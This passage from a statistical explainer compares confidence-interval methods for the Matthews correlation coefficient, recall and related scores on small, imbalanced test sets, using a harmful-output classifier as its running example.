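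The simulated classifiers are equally accurate on positive and negative items, which leads to many false alarms when positives are rare. At a prevalence of 10 percent, the classifier with an MCC of 0.6 detects 89 percent of the positives, but more than half of the items it flags are negative. The classifier in the running example instead has as many misses as false alarms.

The table gives the coverage of the "95 percent" intervals, in percent.

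| Prevalence | True MCC | Plain, n = 50 | Fisher's z, n = 50 | Plain, n = 100 | Fisher's z, n = 100 | Plain, n = 500 | Fisher's z, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 91.3 | 95.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 85.8 | 94.1 | 90.6 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 95.1 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
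| 50% | 0.8 | 88.5 | 97.2 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 94.2 | 95.4 |

Fisher's z gives coverage closer to 95 percent than the plain interval does in all twelve settings with 50 or 100 items, and the improvement is largest where the plain interval's coverage is worst. With rare positives, a true MCC of 0.8 and 100 items, the plain interval misses the true score in 94 of 1,000 samples and Fisher's z misses it in 40. A 95 percent interval should miss it in 50. At 500 items the plain interval's coverage is already within one percentage point of 95 percent, and at 10,000 the two methods are indistinguishable.

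Balanced classes do not guarantee good coverage. At a true MCC of 0.8 and with a balanced test set of 50 items, about 25 per class, the plain interval contains the true MCC only 88.5 percent of the time. The classifier makes only about five errors on such a test set, and the standard error depends heavily on the exact number.

In the same setting, Fisher's z overcovers at 97.2 percent, so its intervals are wider than they need to be. When the observed score is about 0.8, the plain interval runs from 0.63 to 0.97 and the Fisher's z interval from 0.56 to 0.92, which is only 6 percent wider.

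The 94.1 percent coverage for rare positives, a true MCC of 0.8 and 50 items is somewhat too favorable, because Itaya and colleagues left out the trials in which they could not compute an interval, about 11 percent of the total in that setting.

A test set of 100 items with a prevalence of 10 percent contains about ten positives, the same as the number of harmful answers in the running example. If coverage depends mostly on the number of positives, the rows for 0.6 and 0.8 suggest that coverage for the harmful-class MCC is about 92 percent with the plain interval and 95 or 96 percent with Fisher's z. This is only a rough guide, since the classifiers make different kinds of errors.

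### More data does not repair the textbook interval

Itaya and colleagues also tested the textbook Fisher interval. With a prevalence of 10 percent and a true MCC of 0.8, it covered the true score in 62.3 percent of samples at n = 50 and 57.8 percent at n = 10,000.

The delta method predicts this result. With the true cell probabilities, the slope formulas from the previous section give a standard error 2.4 times the textbook one, which implies 57.9 percent coverage in large samples. For true MCCs of 0.6 and 0.4, the predictions are 77.9 and 88.7 percent, and the simulated values at n = 10,000 are the same to one decimal. The delta-method variance is therefore right for large samples. The journal version of *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* adds that Hawkins's more general theory of correlations gives the same large-sample distribution for binary data.

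The textbook interval also fails when the classes are balanced. At n = 10,000, its coverage is 92.7 percent for a true MCC of 0.4 and 75.8 percent for a true MCC of 0.8.

### Three classes

Tamura and colleagues drew 100,000 test sets per setting, with 50, 100, 400 or 800 items in three classes. They used four sets of true probabilities:

- Scenario 1 has three classes of nearly equal size and a classifier that is right 85 percent of the time, with an R_K of 0.77.
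- Scenario 2 also has nearly equal classes, but the classifier is practically guessing, and all its scores are close to 0.
- Scenario 3 has classes that make up 6, 77 and 17 percent of the items. Its R_K is 0.67 and its macro-averaged MCC is 0.59.
- Scenario 4 is another case with unequal classes.

Scenario 3 is most like the running example, but its classifier is much worse on the rare class, identifying only a third of its members. The next table gives coverage in percent.

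| Scenario | Score | Plain, n = 50 | Fisher's z, n = 50 | Plain, n = 100 | Fisher's z, n = 100 | Plain, n = 400 | Fisher's z, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R_K | 92.8 | 95.7 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 94.9 |
| 1 | Macro average | 92.3 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 94.9 |
| 2 | R_K | 93.5 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| 2 | Macro average | 93.2 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
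| 3 | R_K | 91.4 | 95.3 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 95.1 |
| 3 | Macro average | 83.5 | 85.0 | 87.2 | 88.2 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| 4 | R_K | 92.3 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| 4 | Macro average | 90.6 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 94.6 | 94.6 |

In Scenario 3 with 50 items, Fisher's z raises the coverage of R_K from 91.4 to 95.3 percent, which removes the undercoverage. It raises the coverage of the macro average by only 1.5 points, to 85.0 percent, so a nominal 95 percent interval for the macro average would still miss the true score 15 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

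Tamura and colleagues attribute the poor result to the equal weight that the macro average gives each class. In an average test set of 50, the rarest class has three members and the classifier recognizes one of them, yet this class determines a third of the score. Fisher's z helps little, because the transformed interval is also too short when the delta-method standard error is too small. With more data, the coverage of Fisher's z rises from 88.2 percent with about six members of the rare class to 94.2 percent with about 24. The running example, with ten harmful answers, falls between these two sizes.

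As in the running example, R_K depends little on the rare class, which contributes only 6 percent of its numerator in Scenario 3. This is partly why R_K has better coverage.

The transformation also has little effect on scores close to 0, because artanh is almost a straight line there. This explains the small gains in Scenario 2, where coverage was already fairly good. The gains in Scenario 4 are just as small, but coverage there remains too low, at 91.1 percent for the macro average with 50 items.

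### Too high or too low?

A 95 percent interval should lie entirely above the true score in 2.5 percent of samples and entirely below it in another 2.5 percent. An interval that lies too high makes a classifier look better than it is, which is usually the more dangerous mistake for a safety evaluator. Both studies report only the total miss rate, without separating intervals that were too high from those that were too low.

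For the pooled MCC we can work out the split exactly. This score depends only on the number of correct predictions, so its coverage follows from the binomial distribution without any simulation. In Scenario 3 the true accuracy is 0.87. With 50 items, the results are as follows:

| Interval for the pooled MCC | Entirely above the true score | Entirely below the true score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
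| Plain delta | 9.6% | 1.0% | 89.4% |
| Fisher's z | 0% | 2.4% | 97.6% |

The second row leaves out perfect scores, which occur in one sample in a thousand and have no Fisher interval. The coverage figures agree with those Tamura and colleagues obtained by simulation.

Nine out of ten misses of the plain interval overstate the classifier. If an evaluator treated the interval's lower limit as a minimum for the true score, the true score would fall below it in almost 10 percent of samples instead of 2.5 percent. With Fisher's z, all misses understate the classifier. These results are for the pooled MCC, which is a poor score for other reasons, and the split may be less extreme for R_K or the macro average. In the previous section's rough check, the plain interval for the harmful class was also too high.

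The calculation also shows why coverage in small samples can change abruptly. With 47 correct predictions out of 50, the plain interval for accuracy starts at 0.874 and so just misses the true value of 0.870. This outcome occurs in 6.2 percent of samples, so a slightly lower limit would have raised coverage from 89.4 to 95.6 percent. Such jumps can even make coverage fall as the test set grows. In Scenario 1, the plain interval for the pooled MCC covers the true value in 94.1 percent of samples with 50 items and 93.3 percent with 100. Differences of one or two percentage points between neighbouring settings may therefore not reflect a general trend, even when the simulation has almost no random error.

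### Is Fisher's z the better method?

Itaya and colleagues conclude that Fisher's z outperforms the plain interval. Tamura and colleagues write in their results that the transformation "can improve the coverage probabilities", but say in their discussion that it is "inconclusive which method is superior".

Their own figures favour Fisher's z more clearly than that. For R_K and the macro average, its coverage is closer to 95 percent in all 16 comparisons with small test sets (50 or 100 items), and in 30 of 32 comparisons over all test-set sizes. Both exceptions are in Scenario 1 with 800 items, where each method is within 0.2 points of the target.

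The improvement is often tiny, however, and an interval with 85 percent coverage is unsatisfactory even if the alternative has 83.5 percent. Neither study reports the widths of the intervals, so Fisher's z could have better coverage because its intervals are wider. The examples so far suggest that this is a minor factor. For the harmful class in the running example, the Fisher's z interval is 2 percent wider than the plain one.

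### Settings that the simulations leave out

The two studies together cover only ten sets of true probabilities. Positives make up at least 10 percent of the items in the two-class study, and the rarest class in Scenario 3 makes up 6 percent. The harmful class in the running example is rarer, at 3.3 percent. Neither study includes more than three classes, although a harmful-output classifier may have to distinguish many categories of harm.

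A later paper, *A family of divergence-based correlation measures for contingency tables under bivariate normality*, fills some of these gaps indirectly. It applies the same two kinds of interval to a different association score, in tables with four, six or eight categories per side. The simulations use 3,000 to 10,000 items and 100,000 trials per setting. With four categories, both intervals cover the true value 93 to 95 percent of the time. With eight categories and a weak association, coverage is only about 77 percent even at 10,000 items, and Fisher's z raises it by just 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

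The likely reason is that this score is biased upward. It cannot be negative, so chance patterns in a large, sparse table inflate it, and changing the scale does not correct the resulting shift in the interval. R_K can be negative and need not share this bias, so the figures don't apply to it directly. They do show that a large test set can still be too small for the number of cells in its table.

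*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) studied intervals for many performance scores on real medical imaging tasks instead of invented probabilities. It found that macro-averaged scores need more observations than micro-averaged ones for reliable intervals, which fits the results for Scenario 3.

Confidence intervals for F1 can also have low coverage in small samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in simulations with 10 percent prevalence and 30 to 100 items, a common interval based on resampling the test set rarely reached even 90 percent coverage.

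In *Standard Errors for Reliability Coefficients*, Van der Ark (2025) derived delta-method standard errors for correlations and other statistics used in psychological testing, and tested them on simulated yes/no answers. Coverage of the plain intervals was generally satisfactory in larger samples, unless the true value was near the limit of its range. The MCC simulations show the same pattern, and the plain interval's coverage was worst at a true score of 0.8.

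Evaluators who want to check a setting closer to their own can start from the code that Itaya and colleagues and Tamura and colleagues have each published in the statistical language R. Ready-made packages may offer less. For example, the R package mccr, which Iuchi documents in *The Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, returns the two-class score without an interval.

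## Why do small, imbalanced test sets break the interval?

In both simulation studies, coverage was lowest when the test set was small and had a rare class. The delta method assumes that the observed shares are close to the true ones, which is often false for a class with three or ten members. Fisher's z only partly corrects the low coverage.

### A few items determine the standard error

In the harmful-against-the-rest table, the hits, false alarms and misses, 13 in total, account for more than 99.9 percent of the estimated variance, so collecting more harmless answers would barely narrow the interval. If the evaluator added 1,000 of them and the classifier labeled every one correctly, the test set would be more than four times as large, but the standard error would fall only from 0.120 to 0.118. With so many correct rejections, MCC is almost equal to the geometric mean of precision and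 recall, √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.70, which doesn't depend on correct rejections.

The standard error is therefore itself an estimate from about 13 answers, and it can be far off. The next table holds the three false alarms and 287 correct rejections fixed and varies only how many of the ten harmful answers the classifier catches.

| Harmful answers caught | MCC | Standard error | Plain delta interval | Fisher's z interval |
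|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.546 | 0.143 | 0.266 to 0.825 | 0.211 to 0.766 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.690 | 0.120 | 0.455 to 0.925 | 0.379 to 0.861 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.815 | 0.089 | 0.640 to 0.990 | 0.552 to 0.931 |

All three rows could easily come from the same classifier. A classifier that catches 70 percent of harmful answers in the long run will catch exactly five out of ten about 10 percent of the time and exactly nine about 12 percent of the time. When it happens to do well on a test set, the score is higher and the standard error is smaller, so the plain interval is narrowest when the score most overstates the classifier's performance. Fisher's z partly compensates by extending the interval further downward, but it uses the same standard error.

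### A class can be missing

If each item independently has probability p of being harmful, a test set of n items contains no harmful ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Prevalence | 50 items | 100 items | 300 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 18% | 3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

In the running example, a test set of 300 items is unlikely to lack the category that makes up 3.3 percent of items. The risk is greater when a classifier has many categories of harm. If ten categories each make up 1 percent of the items, a test set of 300 has about a 40 percent chance of lacking at least one of them, which leaves that category's MCC undefined. A team can prevent this by fixing the number of items per category in advance, but the MCC is still undefined if the classifier never uses the category's label.

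Evaluators can miss an undefined score because common software reports it as 0. Many use *matthews_corrcoef*, a function from the Python library scikit-learn that has no setting for the undefined case. According to the source file, *sklearn/metrics/_classification.py*, the function returns 0.0 if all the true labels or all the predictions belong to one class, and it does not warn the user that the score is undefined. A warning appears only if the true labels and the predictions all belong to the same class, and it concerns the shape of the confusion table. Scikit-learn does warn the user about undefined F1 and kappa scores. It returns 0.0 for an undefined F1, while *cohen_kappa_score* returns "not a number" or a replacement value chosen by the user for an undefined kappa.

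In a GitHub bug report, *Add zero_division for single class prediction in MCC* (2024), a user complained that the function returned 0 for single-class labels instead of the expected 1. Another contributor retitled the report as a request for an option, but the code still lacked one as of August 2026. The R package mlr3measures also returns 0. According to its documentation, *Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, the formula is undefined in this case, and the package sets the denominator to 1. The score is then 0 because the numerator is also 0.

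Setting an undefined MCC to 0 is defensible and agrees with the limit that Chicco and Jurman derived. But readers will take an MCC of 0 to mean that the classifier is no better than chance, even though a test set without harmful items contains no evidence about whether the classifier can detect them.

With three classes, a missing class no longer produces a suspicious zero. Suppose the ten harmful answers were missing from the running example, leaving 290 answers. R_K would be 0.64 instead of 0.68, and the software would give no warning because the true labels and the predictions would still include more than one class. The macro-averaged MCC would be 0.44 if the evaluator scored the harmful class as 0, and 0.66 if the evaluator left that class out of the average.

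### A perfect sample

The delta method estimates each cell's variance from the cell's observed share, so an empty cell gets a variance of zero. This amounts to assuming that an error absent from the test set can never occur. The plain interval therefore shrinks to a single point when a classifier makes no errors.

The chance of a perfect sample is roughly e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of errors, so this problem is more common with good classifiers than with bad ones. Suppose the true rates of the better classifier from the earlier example are 9 hits, 1 false alarm and 1 miss per 300 answers. Its true MCC is then 0.897, and 13 percent of its test sets would contain no error involving the harmful class. With 1 expected error instead of 2, the figure would be 37 percent.

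A perfect result on ten harmful answers is weak evidence, because a classifier that catches only three-quarters of harmful answers would still catch all ten in 5.6 percent of test sets. Yet the plain interval excludes every true score below 1.

Fisher's z is infinite at a score of 1, so this method usually fails more visibly, with an error or a missing value. But if rounding makes the computer store the score as 0.9999999999999999 instead of 1, z is finite, at about 19, and the interval again collapses to a point at 1 without warning.

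### One bad estimate inside a macro average

A macro-averaged MCC can inherit this false certainty from a single class without showing any sign of it. Suppose the classifier in the running example had labeled all ten harmful answers correctly and raised no false alarms for that class, but had still confused allowed and borderline answers 18 times:

| Predicted grade | Truly allowed | Truly borderline | Truly harmful |
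|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 250 | 8 | 0 |
| Borderline | 10 | 22 | 0 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The macro average is 0.808 with a standard error of 0.042, down from 0.064 in the original table. The plain interval runs from 0.725 to 0.890 and Fisher's z interval from 0.708 to 0.876. Both intervals treat the harmful class's MCC as exactly 1, with no uncertainty. This is easy to miss because the average is well below 1 and both formulas still work. If the class's true MCC were 0.90, the macro average would be about 0.03 too high for that reason alone, and neither interval would allow for this, since both use the same standard error of 0.042.

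A test set with no hits for one class can have the same effect as one with no errors. In Tamura and colleagues' Scenario 3, which had the lowest macro-average coverage, hits for the rarest class make up 2 percent of all items, so 36 percent of 50-item test sets contain none (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36).

A typical test set of this kind might have no hits, 3 false alarms, 2 misses and 45 correct rejections for the class. Its MCC is −0.05, while the true value is 0.26. The delta method estimates a standard error of 0.024 from these counts, but gives 0.25, about ten times as large, when applied to the true probabilities. The estimate is so small because the delta method assigns no variance to the empty hit cell, even though the MCC is by far the most sensitive to changes in that cell.

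At 100 items, 13 percent of test sets still have no hits for the class. This probably explains much of the undercoverage that Tamura and colleagues attribute to equal class weights. When there are no hits, the class score is too low, whereas a class with a perfect score makes the average too high.

### Recounting the unusable trials

*Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* excludes unusable trials separately for each method. This matters most in its sparsest setting, with a prevalence of 10 percent, a true MCC of 0.8 and 50 items. Out of a million trials, 5,258 were unusable for the plain interval and 109,812 for Fisher's z. The published coverages, 85.8 percent for the plain interval and 94.1 percent for Fisher's z, therefore come from different sets of trials.

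The published table contains enough information to put the two methods on the same trials:

1. The plain interval was usable in 1,000,000 − 5,258 = 994,742 trials and covered the true score in 85.81 percent of them, or about 853,600.
2. Fisher's z was usable in 1,000,000 − 109,812 = 890,188 trials and covered the true score in 94.06 percent of them, or about 837,300.
3. The difference in failures is 109,812 − 5,258 = 104,554 trials. These should be the perfect samples, for which the plain method returns an interval and Fisher's z does not. The true cell probabilities imply almost the same number, about 104,900 per million.
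4. In a perfect sample the plain interval is the point 1, which misses the true score of 0.8. All of the plain interval's 853,600 successes must therefore lie among the 890,188 trials that both methods could use.

Dividing the successes by the appropriate number of trials gives the following coverages, of which Itaya and colleagues report only those in the first row:

| Treatment of unusable trials | Plain delta | Fisher's z |
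|---|---|---|
| Left out separately for each method (published) | 0.858 | 0.941 |
| Only trials usable by both methods | 0.959 | 0.941 |
| All trials, with unusable ones counted as misses | 0.854 | 0.837 |
| All trials, with unusable ones given the interval −1 to 1 | 0.859 | 0.947 |

Fisher's z has no advantage on the trials counted for both methods. Coverage there is 0.9 percentage points above the target for the plain interval and 0.9 points below it for Fisher's z. The large difference in the published figures comes entirely from the perfect samples, which count as misses for the plain interval but are left out for Fisher's z.

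The fairest row depends on what an evaluator would do after a perfect score. If they always need an interval, they should count a missing one as a failure, which puts Fisher's z at 83.7 percent. If they would report the test as inconclusive, the last row applies, because that report is equivalent to an interval from −1 to 1, which always contains the true score but is useless. For safety work, a missing interval seems better than one that falsely implies certainty, but Fisher's z gives no interval in 11 percent of these trials, and the evaluator needs another method for those.

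The problem shrinks quickly with more data. At 100 items, with the other settings unchanged, Fisher's z failed in 9,496 trials and the plain interval in 28. On trials where both methods gave a usable interval, coverage is about 96.0 percent for Fisher's z and 91.5 percent for the plain interval. Counting unusable trials as misses lowers coverage to 95.1 and 90.6 percent. Fisher's z is closer to the target in both cases.

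The recount at 100 items is approximate. The true probabilities imply about 11,100 perfect samples per million, but the difference in failures is 9,468. Rounding may have caused some perfect samples to be counted as usable. Correcting for this would change the coverages on shared trials by only about 0.2 percentage points.

In the other ten settings with 50 or 100 items, comparing the methods on shared trials changes the plain interval's coverage by less than half a percentage point. The results therefore still support Fisher's z in general, despite undermining its apparent success in the sparsest setting.

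A similar recount isn't possible for the multiclass study, because Tamura and colleagues do not report how many trials were unusable or how they handled them. The true probabilities in Scenario 3 imply that the rarest class is missing from the true labels or the predictions in about 7 percent of 50-item samples, which leaves the macro average undefined in those samples.

If the study left out these unusable trials, counting them as misses would lower the coverage of Fisher's z from 85.0 percent to about 79 percent. If the study already counted them as misses, coverage among the usable trials would be about 91 percent. Unusable trials can't explain the whole shortfall, because at 100 items they make up only about 0.3 percent of samples and coverage is still only 88.2 percent.

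### What a good interval for R_K leaves open

R_K avoids most of these failures. It is defined as long as the true labels and the predictions each include at least two classes, and it equals 1 only if the classifier gets every item right. In Scenario 3, its Fisher's z interval had 95.3 percent coverage even with 50 items. An evaluator might reasonably choose to report R_K for these reasons.

But the interval works well partly because R_K depends little on the rare class. In the running example, the ten truly harmful answers account for about 16 percent of R_K's estimated variance, compared with 41 percent for the macro average.

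The interval can reveal little about performance on harmful answers, because it can include the score of a classifier that never recognizes one. Suppose a second classifier's true rates match the running table, except that it labels as "borderline" the seven harmful answers that the first classifier caught. Its R_K is 0.583, which falls within both the first classifier's plain interval (0.564 to 0.798) and its Fisher's z interval (0.546 to 0.781).

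If the second classifier labeled those seven answers "allowed" instead, its R_K would be 0.550, still inside Fisher's z interval. For the harmful class, its MCC would be −0.02 and its recall would be zero in either case.

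## Which other interval methods work when positives are few?

An evaluator who mainly wants to know how many harmful answers the classifier misses can put an interval around recall, which R_K's insensitivity to the rare class doesn't affect. Recall is a simple proportion, and statisticians have had good intervals for proportions since the 1920s and 1930s. MCC has no equivalent intervals, and the main alternatives to the delta method for it are to resample the test set or to add small artificial counts to the confusion table before calculating anything.

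### Recall and the false-positive rate

In the running example, the classifier catches 7 of 10 harmful answers and wrongly flags 3 of the 290 others. The plain interval for a proportion computes its standard error from the observed proportion, so it has zero width when the score is perfect, as does the plain delta interval for MCC.

The Wilson interval uses the standard error that each candidate value would imply. It contains every recall r for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of r:

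|observed recall − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/m)

where m is the number of harmful items. For 7 out of 10 this gives 0.40 to 0.89.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. When a classifier catches seven of ten positives, the lower limit is 0.35, the recall at which it would have a 2.5 percent chance of catching seven or more. The upper limit is 0.93, the recall at which it would have a 2.5 percent chance of catching seven or fewer. The interval's coverage is at least 95 percent if the items are independent.

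With ten harmful items there are only eleven possible results, so we can calculate the coverage exactly. The next table shows the coverage for a true recall of 0.7.

| Interval for recall, 10 harmful items | Entirely above the true recall | Entirely below the true recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14.9% | 1.1% | 84.0% |
| Wilson | 2.8% | 4.7% | 92.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% | 1.1% | 98.9% |

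The plain interval overstates the classifier's performance in about one test set in seven. The Wilson interval's coverage is slightly below 95 percent here, but when it misses the true value, it usually understates performance.

Opinions differ on whether to use Wilson or Clopper-Pearson intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, prefer Wilson because Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than necessary. They simulated tests of language models whose true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, nominal 95 percent plain intervals covered the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time, while the coverage of Wilson intervals stayed close to 95 percent even in much smaller tests. Kylie Anglin, in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that both methods work well, as does Agresti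 and Coull's shortcut of adding two successes and two failures before computing the plain interval. For a safety evaluator who treats the lower limit as a minimum, the coverage guarantee of Clopper-Pearson seems worth some extra width.

The choice of method hardly changes the interval for the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. Wilson gives 0.4 to 3.0 percent, and Clopper-Pearson gives 0.2 to 3.0 percent.

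These intervals also give sensible results in cases where MCC fails. If the classifier catches all ten harmful answers, the lower Clopper-Pearson limit for recall solves r¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives about 0.69. The lower Wilson limit is about 0.72. With no false alarms among 290 harmless answers, both methods give an upper limit of about 1.3 percent for the false-positive rate. If the test set contains no harmful answers, the Clopper-Pearson interval for recall runs from 0 to 1, because the data contain no information about recall.

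The same method works for any single kind of error in a table with several grades. For example, the classifier labeled one of the ten harmful answers "allowed", which is probably the mistake a safety team fears most. The Clopper-Pearson interval for that error rate is 0.3 to 44.5 percent.

### Resampling the test set

The bootstrap replaces formulas with repeated sampling. For the harmful-class MCC, the procedure is as follows:

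1. Draw 300 answers at random from the 300 in the test set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some answers appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute MCC from the resampled answers.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.

The spread of the resampled scores stands in for the spread across real test sets, and there are several ways to turn it into an interval. The percentile bootstrap takes the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which is 0.40 to 0.90 in the running example. (The limits vary slightly from run to run, so two decimals are enough.)

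The basic bootstrap reflects those percentiles around the original score. The reasoning is that if resampled scores fall as far as 0.29 below the estimate, the estimate may be as far as 0.29 below the true score. The limits are 2 × 0.69 − 0.90 = 0.48 and 2 × 0.69 − 0.40 = 0.98. This method is a bad choice for a skewed score with a maximum of 1, because the long tail of resampled scores lies below the estimate and reflection turns it into a long tail of optimistic values above it.

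The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap keeps the resampled scores but uses two adjustments to pick different percentiles. The first depends on the share of resampled scores that fall below the original score, about 47 percent here instead of 50. The second, called acceleration, measures skewness by leaving out one item at a time and recomputing the score. In the running example, BCa uses roughly the 1.6th and 96.3rd percentiles, which gives an interval of 0.36 to 0.89.

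All three bootstrap versions treat the observed table as if it were the population, so a cell that is empty in the test set is empty in every resample. This is also the main weakness of the delta method. If the classifier makes no errors on the test set, every resampled table is also free of errors, and the percentile and basic intervals are both the single point 1. The BCa interval is undefined because leaving out an item never changes the score, which makes the acceleration 0/0.

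Software makes it easy to apply the bootstrap without noticing any of this. For the phi coefficient (two-class MCC), the *phi* function in the R package rcompanion offers all three versions and uses the percentile bootstrap with 1,000 resamples by default. Published comparisons for kappa are of limited help. *Evaluation of Inter-Observer Reliability of Animal Welfare Indicators* computed kappa intervals from a closed formula, an ordinary bootstrap and an exact bootstrap, for observers who scored animals on nine farms. The two bootstraps largely agreed, and both gave wide intervals. But because the true kappa on real farms is unknown, the study could compare the intervals' widths but not their coverage.

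### How the bootstrap performed on medical images

André and colleagues tested these methods on a much larger scale, using all 228 combinations of 19 trained models and 12 image-classification tasks with two to six classes. For each combination, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's output scores and treated it as the truth, although it only approximates the real distribution. They then measured coverage on 10,000 simulated test sets of each size from 10 to 250 images.

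Multiclass MCC was one of the six metrics André and colleagues studied, so their results are direct evidence about its bootstrap intervals. However, they show coverage for MCC only in a supplementary plot and give no numbers. They report that the basic bootstrap is nearly always the least reliable of the three. It did best in only one of 54 coverage plots, and that plot was for macro-averaged average precision, not MCC. They found the percentile bootstrap the most robust choice overall.

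For accuracy measured on ten images, median coverage was close to 95 percent for the Wilson interval, 91 percent for the percentile bootstrap and 88 percent for BCa. Wilson's advantage was negligible above about 25 images.

Averaging over classes made a bigger difference. The percentile bootstrap needed about 50 images to reach 94 percent coverage for accuracy, and about three times as many for balanced accuracy, which is the unweighted average of all classes' recalls. André and colleagues suggest that accuracy benefits from pooling, because each image contributes one yes-or-no entry per class, which increases the effective sample size. This explanation isn't convincing, since accuracy still depends only on whether each image is classified correctly. They also suggest that balanced accuracy gives a large weight to classes with very few members, which is a better explanation.

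At 50 images, 23 combinations had unusually poor coverage for balanced accuracy, and 18 of them came from imbalanced datasets. These 18 are not independent evidence, because they all belong to two of the twelve tasks. Thirteen come from one set of skin images in which 2 percent are positive. A test set of 50 then has one positive image on average and none 36 percent of the time. Coverage in these thirteen cases was between 8 and 50 percent. The five remaining failures involved models that scored at chance level. These models probably gave nearly every image the same label, which would leave the resampled scores almost constant.

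Seven real classifiers had an accuracy of 98 percent on the skin images, mostly because 98 percent of the images are negative. Coverage for their accuracy was only 57 to 69 percent, and perfect samples account for most of the shortfall. A classifier with 98 percent accuracy gets all 50 images right in 36 percent of test sets, and the percentile interval is then the single point 1.

### Adding pseudo-counts

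Since the trouble comes from empty or nearly empty cells, Anglin proposed adding one invented item to each of the four cells of the two-class table before resampling for the percentile bootstrap. The table in the running example becomes 8 hits, 4 false alarms, 4 misses and 288 correct rejections, and each resample contains 304 items.

Anglin ran the test on F1 at a prevalence of 10 percent, with every combination of precision and recall from 0.50 to 0.95. Test sets ranged from 30 to 500 items, with 1,000 simulated sets per setting. The ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90 percent coverage with 30 to 100 items and was often still below 95 percent with 100 to 300. With one pseudo-count per cell, coverage was almost always about 95 percent.

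These results should carry over reasonably well to F1 in the running example. F1 ignores correct rejections, so 300 items with 3.3 percent prevalence are much like 100 items with 10 percent prevalence. The results may also carry over to MCC, because MCC and F1 are both essentially averages of precision and recall when the class is rare, but this is less certain because nobody has tested it.

For the harmful-class MCC, the pseudo-count bootstrap gives an interval of 0.39 to 0.85. After a perfect test, it gives 0.76 to 1. The upper limit is still 1 because about 13 percent of resamples leave out both errors added by the pseudo-counts.

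An evaluator can also combine pseudo-counts with Fisher's z. Adding half an item to each cell of the perfect table gives 10.5 hits, 0.5 false alarms, 0.5 misses and 290.5 correct rejections, which lowers MCC from 1 to 0.953. Fisher's z, which fails at an MCC of 1, then gives an interval of 0.70 to 0.99.

A rough calculation puts a sensible lower limit after a perfect test at about 0.8. A classifier that averages 3.7 errors involving the harmful class per 300 answers has a 2.5 percent chance of making none in a test of that size. If ten of the 300 answers are harmful, its true MCC is about 0.81 when half the errors are misses and half are false alarms, and 0.79 when all are misses. Lower limits of 0.76 and 0.70 are therefore somewhat cautious, but far more reasonable than a limit of 1.

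### Bayesian intervals

Bayesian methods use almost the same calculation, but they start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which true values are plausible before the test, and update it with the data. A 95 percent credible interval contains the true score with 95 percent probability, given the data and the prior.

For a confusion table, the usual prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which describes sets of shares that add up to 1. With all its parameters equal to 1, it treats every possible set of cell probabilities as equally likely. The update consists of adding the observed counts to the parameters. An interval for MCC then takes four steps:

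1. Add 1 to each cell, which gives 8, 4, 4 and 288.
2. Draw a random set of four cell probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with those parameters.
3. Compute MCC from the four probabilities.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The interval is 0.41 to 0.84 for the running table and 0.76 to 0.99 for the perfect one. These intervals resemble those from the pseudo-count bootstrap because both methods add one item per cell and generate random cell shares with the same average and nearly the same variance.

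Bowyer and colleagues recommend this method for scores that are not simple averages. They mention MCC as an example but tested only F1. Their Bayesian intervals had almost exactly the stated coverage at all sample sizes from 3 to 100, while bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than stated.

That test was an easy one for credible intervals because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true cell probabilities from the same Dirichlet distribution that they used as the prior. Under this condition, credible intervals are mathematically guaranteed to have the right coverage on average. This choice of distribution also made the simulated classes mostly well balanced, and the positive class made up less than 10 percent of the items in only about 3 percent of the simulated populations. In further simulations with mismatched priors, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of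 the plain intervals, but this doesn't show that a class with a prevalence of 3 percent gets 95 percent coverage.

Coverage can be very poor for a classifier that is almost perfect. Suppose a classifier makes on average 0.1 errors involving the harmful class per 300 answers, giving it a true MCC of about 0.995. Around 90 percent of its tests would be perfect, and each of those would give a credible interval that ends at 0.989, just below the true value. These intervals err on the cautious side. The pseudo-count bootstrap avoids this failure because its interval extends to 1.

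Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020), in *Classifier uncertainty*, build the table from prevalence, recall and the true-negative rate (the share of harmless items that the classifier does not flag), each with its own flat prior. This is close to the Dirichlet method, because a Dirichlet prior with parameters of 1 also implies flat, independent priors for recall and the true-negative rate. Only the prior for prevalence differs, and with 300 items it has little effect.

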